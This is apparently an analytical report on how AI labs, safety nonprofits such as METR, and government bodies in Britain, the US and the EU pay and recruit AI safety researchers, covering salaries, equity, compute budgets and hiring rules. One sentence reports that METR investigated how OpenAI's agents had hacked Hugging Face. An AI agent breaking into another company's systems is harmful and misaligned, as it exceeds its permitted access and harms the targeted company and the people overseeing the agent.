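Jacob Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of someone giving up money. Coxon was not a safety researcher in the usual sense, having spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of the equity was due to vest. Anthropic went public about ten weeks after the resignation.

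### Tools as a form of pay

Researchers also choose labs for the research they can do there. Safety work increasingly means running large experiments on advanced models, often with AI agents writing the code, and both the experiments and the agents cost money. A shortage of computing power at universities also helps push academics towards the labs.

The best figure on this comes from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, valued at the company's list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

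The table below converts the daily figure to a yearly one by assuming that the researcher uses the same amount each day and works 230 days a year.

| Assumption | AI use per year |
| --- | --- |
| $2,400 a day, working days only | $552,000 |
| $2,400 a day, every day of the year | $876,000 |
| Working days only, at half of list price | $276,000 |
| Working days only, at the mid-August rate of $600 | $138,000 |

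The half-price row accounts for OpenAI paying only what it costs to run its own models, which is presumably less than it charges. The actual discount isn't public. The August rate comes from Mink's *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, which put the median at more than $600 a day.

The main estimate of the gap in tools, $552,000, is three times the $181,000 gap in base salary between a London lab and AISI. Even the half-price estimate is larger than the salary gap. The $552,000 would also pay about 11 postdoctoral researchers at roughly $50,000 each, the figure given in Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*. The gap in shares is larger than the gap in tools, at $800,000 to $1.5 million.

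These totals are based on one moment in a very fast rise. Going from $600 to $2,400 takes two doublings, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last, since another year of it would raise the median researcher's use to almost $10 million a day. A proper yearly total would need daily figures for the whole year, minus what researchers elsewhere spend. If someone at AISI used $200 of AI a day, the yearly gap would shrink by $46,000.

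The value of all this use is less clear. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three quarters of the time on complex code for running models. Some of the $2,400 must therefore pay for work that is thrown away. Mink thought early access to strong models and large budgets for running them could give the labs an advantage, but noted that its size is still hard to measure.

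A lab's wealth also doesn't guarantee its safety staff a share of its computing power. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, he complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's median covers researchers in general, so the median for its safety teams could be higher or lower.

Still, a lab's tools probably attract committed researchers more than its salaries do. A nonprofit with enough money could buy the same amount of AI use at list price, and many candidates might value that more than a raise, but it couldn't buy the early access to unreleased models that AISI can offer.

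### Is influence greater inside or outside?

Some people would stay at a lab even if an oversight body matched the lab's pay and computing power, because they believe they can do more good there. Others think this belief is wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at AISI, worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before moving to government, and has argued that senior researchers should take roles outside the labs. One more experienced safety researcher may change little at a large lab that already has many, but a government team with only two or three may depend on the next one to assess a lab's safety claims and train junior staff.

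In an open letter of October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked lab employees to quit (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). Bengio accepted that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model out. Bengio also rejected the claim that each American company, or the United States as a whole, must get to self-improving AI first because its rivals are worse.

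The letter was partly a job advertisement for LawZero, Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio told readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". He therefore has an interest in the answer, though a much smaller one than a lab employee with unvested shares.

People who stay rarely deny the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. In the statement Antonin quoted, he still thought Anthropic was "trying its best". Benton describes former colleagues as feeling trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. Coxon saw the same mood as resigned acceptance, with people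 keeping their heads down and making their own work as safe as they could.

Carlsmith had set out a fuller defence a year earlier, arguing that labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example of how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Even someone who mainly wants to slow AI development might therefore achieve more from inside. Carlsmith wasn't sure that Anthropic does more good than harm, but thought that a person could do good there either way. Carlsmith also conceded that Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's safety researchers, and that one more would make this worse.

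The disagreement is largely about who replaces a researcher who leaves a lab. Bengio's advice could backfire if the lab replaces a careful safety researcher with a careless one, but if the replacement is about as good, the lab loses little and an oversight body gains a lot. An equally good replacement seems more likely for junior posts, which have many good applicants, than for the few people who can persuade a chief executive to delay a release.

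Coxon's case gives some support to both sides. Public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), though lab chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown in the same days. Other people had left labs with similar warnings and got less notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that the difference this time was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

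Pay may also shape these beliefs about influence in ways the researchers can't detect, a risk Carlsmith acknowledged. In the comments, an Anthropic employee who holds equity thought it had a tiny effect on their judgement compared with friends, status and a secure job, but accepted that outsiders might not believe this. Bengio, who was mostly at a university at the time, wrote in his letter that he had played down AI risk for years to keep doing work he loved.

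## How do safety nonprofits set pay, and can they compete?

Safety nonprofits can match the labs' salaries if their donors will pay. METR more or less does, but it still can't hire enough people. US law restricts nonprofit pay less than one might expect. The harder problems are the cost of offering enough cash to make up for a lab's shares and the small number of people who can do the work.

### What the law allows

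An American charity may not distribute its earnings to the people who run it, so it cannot offer ordinary equity. It can pay them well if the pay is reasonable, which tax regulations define as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. The comparison can include for-profit companies.

The penalties for overpaying apply to people with substantial influence over the charity, such as its executive director, and usually not to researchers who have no part in running it. If a director earns $700,000 and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides that $500,000 would have been reasonable, the director has to return the extra $200,000 with interest and pay a 25% tax on it ($50,000). A director who doesn't return the money in time owes a further tax of 200% ($400,000). The IRS needs good evidence to overturn a salary decision if board members with no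 stake in it approved the salary, relied on data about comparable jobs and recorded their reasons.

OpenAI's early history shows how much room these rules leave for high pay. It started as a nonprofit, and its 2016 tax return listed more than $1.9 million for one top researcher and over $800,000 for another, Ian Goodfellow, who worked there for only part of the year. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, which summarised a *New York Times* report on the return, also reports that salaries and benefits made up over $7 million of the $11 million OpenAI spent in its first year. Ten years later, METR's highest advertised salary is about a quarter of that $1.9 million.

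Even so, OpenAI, the best-paying nonprofit in AI, set up a for-profit company under its control in 2019, partly to raise capital and partly to offer its staff equity. Nonprofits are barred from offering equity, so OpenAI moved its researchers into the company.

### What it would cost to replace shares with cash

A nonprofit could try to make up for the missing shares with larger salaries. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If each earned $394,000, the middle of METR's advertised range, their salaries would total $9.85 million a year. The table shows the cost of adding cash equal to the average yearly share grants at Anthropic and OpenAI. That cost includes a 21% federal tax that nonprofits owe on pay above $1 million. The tax used to apply only to a nonprofit's five best-paid employees, but since 2026 it has covered all employees.

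| Cash added to each salary | Total pay per researcher | Tax per researcher | Extra yearly cost for 25 researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800,000 (Anthropic's average) | $1,194,000 | $40,740 | $21.0 million |
| $1,500,000 (OpenAI's average) | $1,894,000 | $187,740 | $42.2 million |

METR's technical pay bill would roughly triple in the first case and quintuple in the second. These sums are large for a charity, but possible to raise. The $200 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero would cover the cheaper option for more than nine years.

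But paying in cash puts a nonprofit at a disadvantage to a lab that can pay in shares. A lab spends no money when it grants shares, because its existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. A nonprofit has to raise every dollar it pays, and raise it again the next year. Its researchers also know that their cash will never be worth ten times as much, as many people at the labs hoped their shares would be when they joined.

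METR also takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from people who work at the frontier labs. This protects its independence but could cost it large donations, since Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion in equity. METR does use large amounts of free AI from the companies it evaluates, which saves it a big computing bill but doesn't fund salaries.

### Donors and public salaries

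Donors often judge charities by how little they spend on overheads, meaning administration and fundraising. Researchers' salaries at a research nonprofit aren't overheads, because research is what donors are paying for. But high salaries can still put donors off, especially if those donors expect people who work for a good cause to make some sacrifice.

Much of AI safety's money has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In the comments on *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former chief economist of the nonprofit IDinsight argued that charities keep salaries down even when they have the money, because the top ones appear on Form 990 and donors "will be scared away". Foundations don't have this worry because they give money away instead of asking for it. The commenter had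 watched talented staff steadily leave nonprofits for the foundations that fund them.

Nonprofits also base salaries on each other's. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites an analysis of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, in which chief executives' pay mostly followed pay at organisations of similar size and depended only modestly on performance. The legal test probably encourages this, since the safest way to defend a salary is to show that comparable employers pay the same.

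A nonprofit's pay therefore depends largely on which employers its board treats as comparable. METR compares itself with the labs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, compares itself mainly with other foundations, according to an employee who replied in the same discussion. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, announced in 2021 that it would pay about 30% less than a person could earn in industry. Lightcone's formula would give a salary of about $346,000 if applied to $495,000, the middle of the range in Anthropic's visa filings. That is within METR's range but below its midpoint.

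### Should a mission-driven group pay the market rate?

Lightcone's announcement prompted a LessWrong essay, *Considerations on Compensation*, about whether an organisation with plenty of money should pay what its staff could earn elsewhere. The first argument for doing so is that low pay shrinks the hiring pool for the sake of savings the organisation doesn't need. It could lose useful staff such as a parent with a mortgage or somebody still paying off student debt, and there is no reason to think they would be worse at testing AI models.

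*Remuneration in effective altruism* similarly argues that average pay across the wider movement should be substantial because the effect on incentives is worth more than the extra cost. The Coefficient Giving employee gave the example of animal advocacy, where groups had pushed salaries up. The employee believed this had made the field more professional and reduced workplace harassment, since employers with more applicants could more easily replace staff who behaved badly.

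A commenter on *Considerations on Compensation* rejected the idea of matching Google's pay. The commenter had repeatedly turned down Google and Facebook for companies offering about half as much, and hadn't found the choice difficult. They argued that an organisation should pay whatever leaves both sides better off, which for some people is far below the market rate. Stern's biologists gave up only a quarter of their pay, but one unusually willing person is weak evidence about the average. The example does suggest that a small organisation might fill its posts with such people.

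The best argument against market pay is its cost. Suppose a nonprofit employs 25 researchers at $350,000 each and could attract five more by offering $450,000. It can't easily pay the new hires $100,000 more than colleagues doing the same job, so everyone gets the raise, and the total salary bill rises from $8.75 million to $13.5 million. Each new hire in effect costs $950,000 a year, because more than half of the extra money goes to staff who were already willing to work for less.

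Whether that is a good use of money depends on what else it could buy. If the nonprofit could spend $950,000 hiring and training two good people from outside the labs, the raise looks wasteful. But if the work needs somebody who has trained a frontier model, the nonprofit may not be able to train anyone in time. METR partly avoids the problem. It says in its job advertisements that it may pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the stated range (METR, 2026), which lets it raise one offer without raising all of them.

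Another argument for low pay is that it screens out people who don't share the organisation's aims. Someone replying to the forum post *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* doubted this, citing research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola which found that people's willingness to make sacrifices for others was only weakly related to how much they cared about helping effectively. If so, a low salary would select people who are good at going without, but not necessarily people with good judgement about AI risk. The Mexican and Zambian experiments also cast doubt on the screening argument.

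High pay can also harm other nonprofits. If METR raises salaries and hires from Redwood Research, AI oversight as a whole may gain little. Once people are used to a high salary, they may not want to leave for a lower-paying organisation where they would be more useful. Coefficient Giving tries to counter this by offering a modest severance payment to staff who leave voluntarily. One employee there said several colleagues had since moved to lower-paid nonprofit jobs, though nobody knows how many would have left without the payment.

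The case for paying lab-level salaries seems stronger for an organisation like METR, which recruits from the same pool as the labs, can raise the money, and does work that is hard to do without experience of frontier models. The case is much weaker for a small group that hires writers or policy analysts, whose other offers often come from think tanks.

### How METR's pay rose

An older METR advertisement, *ML Research Engineer/Scientist*, offered $158,000 to $276,000. Another undated METR advertisement, for research engineers, offered $180,000 to $420,000. By 2026, METR's range for technical staff was $285,548 to $503,116, about 80% higher at both ends than in the first advertisement.

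METR's description of its pay changed too. A general application form that is still online calls METR's pay, excluding equity, competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its careers page now compares its pay with that of top AI labs, which is much more expensive to match. Pay has also increased for staff who are not researchers. An infrastructure engineer, who keeps the servers and testing software running, can earn up to $428,581. METR's *Technical Recruiter*, an advertisement from about 2024, listed a salary of $150,000 to $200,000, so the recruiter could have earned about as much as the law allows for most federal AI specialists.

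Benefits have also improved. The old form lists little beyond health insurance, disability cover and a mental health allowance. METR now offers 21 weeks of parental leave and matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. Federal limits on employee contributions cap that match at about $24,500 for most people in 2026, which is useful but very small compared with the shares lab employees receive.

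Perhaps the most valuable benefit METR offers is an H-1B visa without a lottery, which costs it almost nothing. Companies usually have to enter the lottery to hire a foreign researcher on this visa, because Congress limits the number of new ones each year. Nonprofit research organisations are exempt, so METR can hire people whom OpenAI or Anthropic might be unable to employ in the United States. An employee who later wanted to move to a lab on an H-1B would normally have to enter the lottery then, which may also help METR keep people.

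### What matching salaries has achieved

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told *Business Insider* in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was short of people. It had 35 staff, and she said it would ideally be many times larger. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Business Insider* article, salaries of up to $503,000 had not ended the shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, including how AI models reason internally.

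Barnes's claim is more believable than most statements about a charity's finances, since directors usually have good reason to tell donors that money is the problem. But "people, not money" separates two problems that can overlap. If someone would join METR for $1.2 million but not for $500,000, money is what keeps them away, even if METR has plenty of it. Barnes may think that hardly any such people exist, or that paying them so much would be wrong or would upset donors. METR's willingness to exceed its pay range suggests that she thinks there are at least a few.

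Matching base salary has probably been most helpful to people who want to join METR but couldn't take a large cut in cash income. A researcher earning $394,000 can live comfortably in Berkeley and save money. But METR can't replace a lab's shares, which make up most of a lab researcher's pay.

Some of METR's growth may also have come from other nonprofits. In August 2026 Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood Research employee working for METR on contract, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026). He helped METR investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR now lists him among its technical staff. If he has moved for good, Redwood has lost an experienced researcher to METR.

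Higher salaries can't quickly create more people with the right skills. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that there are too few people to staff the independent auditors that lawmakers want, and that training more may take longer than many expect. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, plus independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. METR says its evaluations are not yet fast, reliable or numerous enough to have a formal role in regulation.

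Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks that clear rules might attract more lab employees even without shares. According to 金融界, he argued that the field could grow very quickly once industry standards or government regulation gave it a settled role. This is plausible, because an evaluator's job is more attractive when companies must act on the findings. It also fits part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to lab employees and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

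Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Irwin reports that six METR staff were due to receive such access. METR has previously worked with five AI developers, and placing six people at each would take 30 people, more than the number of technical staff listed on its website.

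## What special pay have governments created for AI specialists?

Government pay scales cover whole civil services, so governments can't simply offer salaries like METR's. Britain has gone furthest in working around this, where AISI pays technical staff a cash allowance worth roughly 60% to 100% of their base salaries. The United States has several exceptions to its pay rules, but most raise pay modestly or only speed up hiring. The European Commission has no special pay for AI specialists and hires them on the same scale as its other contract staff.

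Pay explains only part of the difference in staffing between these offices. The US centre that tests AI models can pay specialists about as much as AISI does, yet it has less than a third of AISI's staff, probably because its budget is small. In Brussels, slow hiring and a rule that staff must be EU citizens seem to matter at least as much as pay.

### Why ordinary pay scales fall behind

A civil service pay scale sets salaries by grade, and each grade covers jobs of similar responsibility in many professions. An engineer who tests AI models may be in the same grade as a lawyer or a press officer. If a department had 2,000 people in a grade and needed to pay 20 AI engineers an extra £40,000 a year each, raising the salary for the whole grade would cost £80 million a year, nearly all of it for people the department can already hire. An allowance for the engineers alone would cost £800,000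 a year.

Government pay scales also change slowly, because governments usually revise them only once a year to keep up with prices or general pay. In April 2025, the lowest graduate-level grade for EU contract staff started at €4,320 a month, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) lists a starting rate of €4,449 from July, a rise of 3%. By comparison, METR's advertised range rose by about 80% within a few years.

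An allowance also commits a government to less than a higher salary does. A department can reduce or end the allowance if demand for AI specialists falls, and it needn't count towards a pension that the state will pay for decades.

### Britain's technical allowance

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for researchers and engineers, lists the institute's five levels of technical pay. The last column below shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary.

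| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Pension contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

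The top level is worth about $194,000, more than the $175,000 that Gardhouse and colleagues gave as AISI's maximum for senior technical staff. They may have left out Level 7.

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 brings a larger allowance but no extra pension. The main civil service scheme adds 2.32% of each year's pensionable pay to the researcher's yearly pension. A year at Level 7 therefore adds about £1,730, rather than the £3,360 it would add if the allowance were pensionable.

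The British government already had a pay framework that lets departments pay extra to digital specialists such as software developers and data scientists. It was built for people who run government websites and databases. AISI's researchers are exempt from it because their work needs deep knowledge of frontier AI safety and advanced model designs.

The allowance has not kept researchers' pay rising, however. An older AI Security Institute advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*, lists the same totals at all five levels but lower base salaries. At Level 7, the base was £68,770 and the allowance £76,230. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so someone at that level now gets about £1,690 more in pension contributions but no more cash. AISI seems to fix the total and use the allowance to make up the difference, so ordinary civil service pay rises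 don't increase its researchers' cash pay.

Managers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) evidently see a problem with its pay system. In 2026 they advertised for somebody to work on pay full time. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* lists the technical allowance and staff retention among the postholder's main tasks. The job also includes preparing the case for individual senior salaries and developing "non-standard reward approaches". These issues are top priorities for AISI's director and chief technical officer, and one measure of success is "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues". The advertisement gives no figures for how many people AISI has lost.

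The pay lead's salary is £44,620. A Level 4 researcher's base salary is only £2,735 higher, but the researcher receives at least £37,645 on top of it. Differences like this may be necessary, but they could cause resentment where technical and policy staff work closely together.

Another large rise for technical staff would also leave some of them earning more than AISI's director. AISI offered £100,000 to £162,500 for a new director in June 2026 (the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). A director at the bottom of that range would earn less than any researcher at Level 5 or above, and one at the top would earn only £17,500 more than a Level 7 researcher.

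### How AISI hires faster than the rest of government

The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which means advertising jobs publicly and selecting on merit. This takes time. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026).

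The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission tried what it calls class approvals, so that AISI would not have to request an exception for every candidate. AISI could hire a small number of people without open competition if their jobs were of an agreed type and they passed technical and behavioural interviews. After AISI reported on how it had used this freedom, the Commission raised its quota. Other government bodies now have similar arrangements.

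These exceptions make hiring faster, but departments use them to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so recruits do not get permanent posts.

AISI also has more freedom over nationality. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, while policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Security vetting partly limits this freedom. Not every job requires clearance, but AISI states in its technical job advertisements that it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest clearance usually requires ten. An American researcher could therefore get an offer and a visa but be unable to do some of the most sensitive work.

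AISI's technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to more than 100 in June 2026. Its total staff apparently fell from around 250 to around 200 over the same period, although the two counts may treat contractors and people on loan differently.

AISI does not publish a turnover rate. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but their departures may have had nothing to do with money. *Why I joined AISI*, Irving's account of his reasons for joining in 2024, does not mention pay.

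### America's exceptions to the federal pay ceiling

Most US federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Pay is higher in expensive cities, but by law it can't exceed the salary of an assistant secretary, a mid-level political appointee, which was $195,200 in 2025. Someone at the top step of the top grade in Washington earned that much. In San Francisco, where the local supplement is larger, most steps in the top grade are capped at that amount, so moving up from one capped step to the next brings no raise.

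Agencies have several ways around parts of this system, shown here with 2025 pay limits:

| Arrangement | Pay | Main feature or restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hiring | No change | Skips the usual ranking of applicants |
| NIST's own pay system | Same ceiling, $195,200 | More freedom over starting salaries |
| Senior scientific posts | Up to $225,700 | Few posts, for senior experts |
| Critical-position pay | Up to $250,600 | Outside approval; at most 800 posts in the whole government |
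| Temporary assignments | The home employer's salary | Up to two years, extendable to four |
| US Tech Force | About $150,000–$200,000 | Two-year terms, mostly for early-career staff |

Direct hiring speeds up recruitment but does not raise pay. Since late 2023, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, has let agencies use it for several kinds of AI job. Agencies can make an offer to a qualified engineer without first scoring and ranking all applicants.

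The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST has run its own pay system since the late 1980s, with a few broad bands instead of the 15 grades. A recruit to the top ordinary grade in Washington would normally have started at about $168,000 in 2025. NIST can start such a person on a higher salary, but not above the pay ceiling.

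Critical-position pay is the most generous option for a permanent federal employee. An agency has to show that the job needs extremely rare expertise and that it can't fill the job well at normal pay. The Office of Personnel Management then decides in consultation with the White House budget office. The $250,600 limit on critical-position pay was still about $35,000 below the lowest salary that METR now advertises. A researcher with a base salary of $430,000 at an American lab who took a job at that limit would lose 42% of base salary and all the equity.

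Temporary assignments avoid the pay ceiling. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or eligible nonprofit can lend someone to a federal agency and keep paying the salary it set, and the agency can reimburse some or all of the cost. Private companies can't take part, so an agency can borrow a professor this way but not an OpenAI engineer.

The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists. Its pay is good for someone a few years out of university but does little to help an agency recruit a senior AI researcher. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers questioned how the programme fitted with the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees, and that one suggested technologists had become nervous about working in government.

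### Little money for the US testing centre

The centre that most needs these arrangements opened as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

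Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) compares this with the $55 million that NIST received for AI work and NIST's total budget of $1.85 billion. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's yearly budget to about $15 million.

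The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a bare minimum. The institute assumed an average salary of $195,200 and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per employee, then added money for other overheads, outside contracts and computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

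Higher pay would reduce that number unless the budget grew. Raising 33 salaries from $195,200 to $394,000, the middle of METR's range, would cost another $6.6 million a year, or 44% of the centre's budget. But the Institute for Progress thinks senior researchers and team leaders need pay above the ordinary ceiling, and recommends using the senior scientific posts for this. It regards temporary assignments as a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for the minimum version of the centre.

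The comparison with Britain also suggests that the US centre is limited by its budget. AISI's top technical pay of $194,000 is almost identical to the federal ceiling, but AISI has almost six times as much funding as the US centre and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has around 200 people, so the US centre must have fewer than about 67. However, American labs pay more than London ones, so the same salary is less competitive in Washington.

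The centre has still recruited some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre should recruit them for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Short stays make sense for people who can afford two years on a federal salary but not ten, though they also mean the centre must keep replacing its most experienced staff.

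The centre may get more funding. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, and a bipartisan House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Even with more funding, candidates may still worry about political interference after the White House removed Collin Burns, the centre's new head, four days into the job.

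### The European Commission's contract grades

The AI Office recruits specialists as contract agents, temporary staff on pay and conditions set by EU law. In the summer of 2026 it invited applications for about 40 posts enforcing the AI Act (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Engineers, lawyers and operations staff all belong to the same function group, which covers graduate-level work.

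Basic salaries in that group run from €4,449 to €9,335 a month, or about €53,000 to €112,000 a year. But a recruit's entry grade depends on experience, and even very experienced people start well below the top. The European Defence Agency, which uses the same grades, applies the rules below. Dollar figures use a rate of $1.18 to the euro.

| Professional experience | Entry grade | Yearly basic salary from July 2025 |
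| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €53,392 (about $63,000) |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €60,410 (about $71,000) |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €77,335 (about $91,000) |

Contract agents normally move up one step every two years, which would raise a grade 14 recruit's basic salary by about 4% after four years, not counting the yearly revision of the whole pay scale. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years. Few specialists are likely to earn close to €112,000 within six years.

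*Regulating AI Agents* gives a range of $52,000 to $109,000, which almost exactly matches the euro scale of early 2025, so Gardhouse and colleagues probably did not convert the figures from euros. If so, a London lab's base salary is about 3.5 times the middle of the AI Office's range, not 4.1 times. For a new recruit with at least five years' experience, though, the lab still pays 3.6 to 4.7 times as much.

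Allowances add a lot to some Commission employees' pay. An engineer with ten years' experience who moves to Brussels from another country with a partner and two children gets a basic salary of €5,034 a month. The household allowance adds about €342 and the allowance for two children €1,054. The expatriation allowance, which is 16% of the sum of these three amounts, adds another €1,029. The total is €7,459 a month, or about €89,500 a year, 48% more than the basic salary. A single engineer from Brussels would get none of these allowances, because the Commission pays them for having a family or coming from abroad, not for scarce skills as AISI does.

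AISI's allowance is worth about €55,000 a year in the middle of Level 5. Giving that much to 40 people at the AI Office would cost €2.2 million a year, which is little compared with the €46.5 million the office started with. The obstacle is legal and political. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change staff rules that apply to all the EU institutions, and other groups of scarce specialists would surely ask for the same allowance.

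### The AI Office's delays

In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities at the AI Office, which had more than 125 employees and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Gardhouse and colleagues give its target as 140 full-time posts. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, told the European Parliament that the Commission was aiming for 202 by the end of 2025. These targets may not all cover the same group of staff.

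By mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When it gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on August 2, its two enforcement units had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring the two units to 111 if nobody left, but those posts depend on a budget the EU had not yet agreed when it advertised them. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that they needed at least 200 people.

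Two senior vacancies show that low pay can't be the whole explanation. The safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The post of lead scientific adviser took longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission was still recruiting in May 2025, and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became public only in the summer of 2026.

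Advisers at the Commission normally hold one of two senior grades, the lower of which starts at €16,523 a month, or about $234,000 a year. That is more than AISI's director can earn, but below the bottom of the range for senior technical staff at the labs' European offices. Pay may therefore have put off some lab researchers, but at least one suitable academic would very likely have taken the job sooner at that salary.

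Applicants for the AI Office's 2027 specialist posts had to fill in a form by September 8, 2026 and register separately in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. When a vacancy comes up, the AI Office searches its list for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a job, and a successful applicant could wait from about four months to more than a year, depending on when a post opens. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

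### Can the effect of pay be separated from the rest?

None of the three offices publishes its vacancy rate, its turnover rate or the reasons candidates give for turning down offers, so headcounts are the best available substitute.

| | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for experienced technical staff | Up to $194,000 | Up to $195,200, or more in a few posts | Up to about $91,000 on entry, before allowances |
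| Latest staff count | About 200 | Fewer than about 67 | More than 140 |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Not published | Most of the 40-plus in the safety unit |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost any nationality | Normally US citizens | EU citizens |
| Known moves and departures | Two senior scientists | The director, removed after four days | At least two people to AISI in 2025 |

AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office, which fits the difference in pay, but AISI also hires faster, recruits from almost anywhere and started with twice as much money. London also has a large AI industry, and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that European AI experts tend to choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. All of these advantages would help AISI hire more staff, so the headcounts can't show how much each one contributes.

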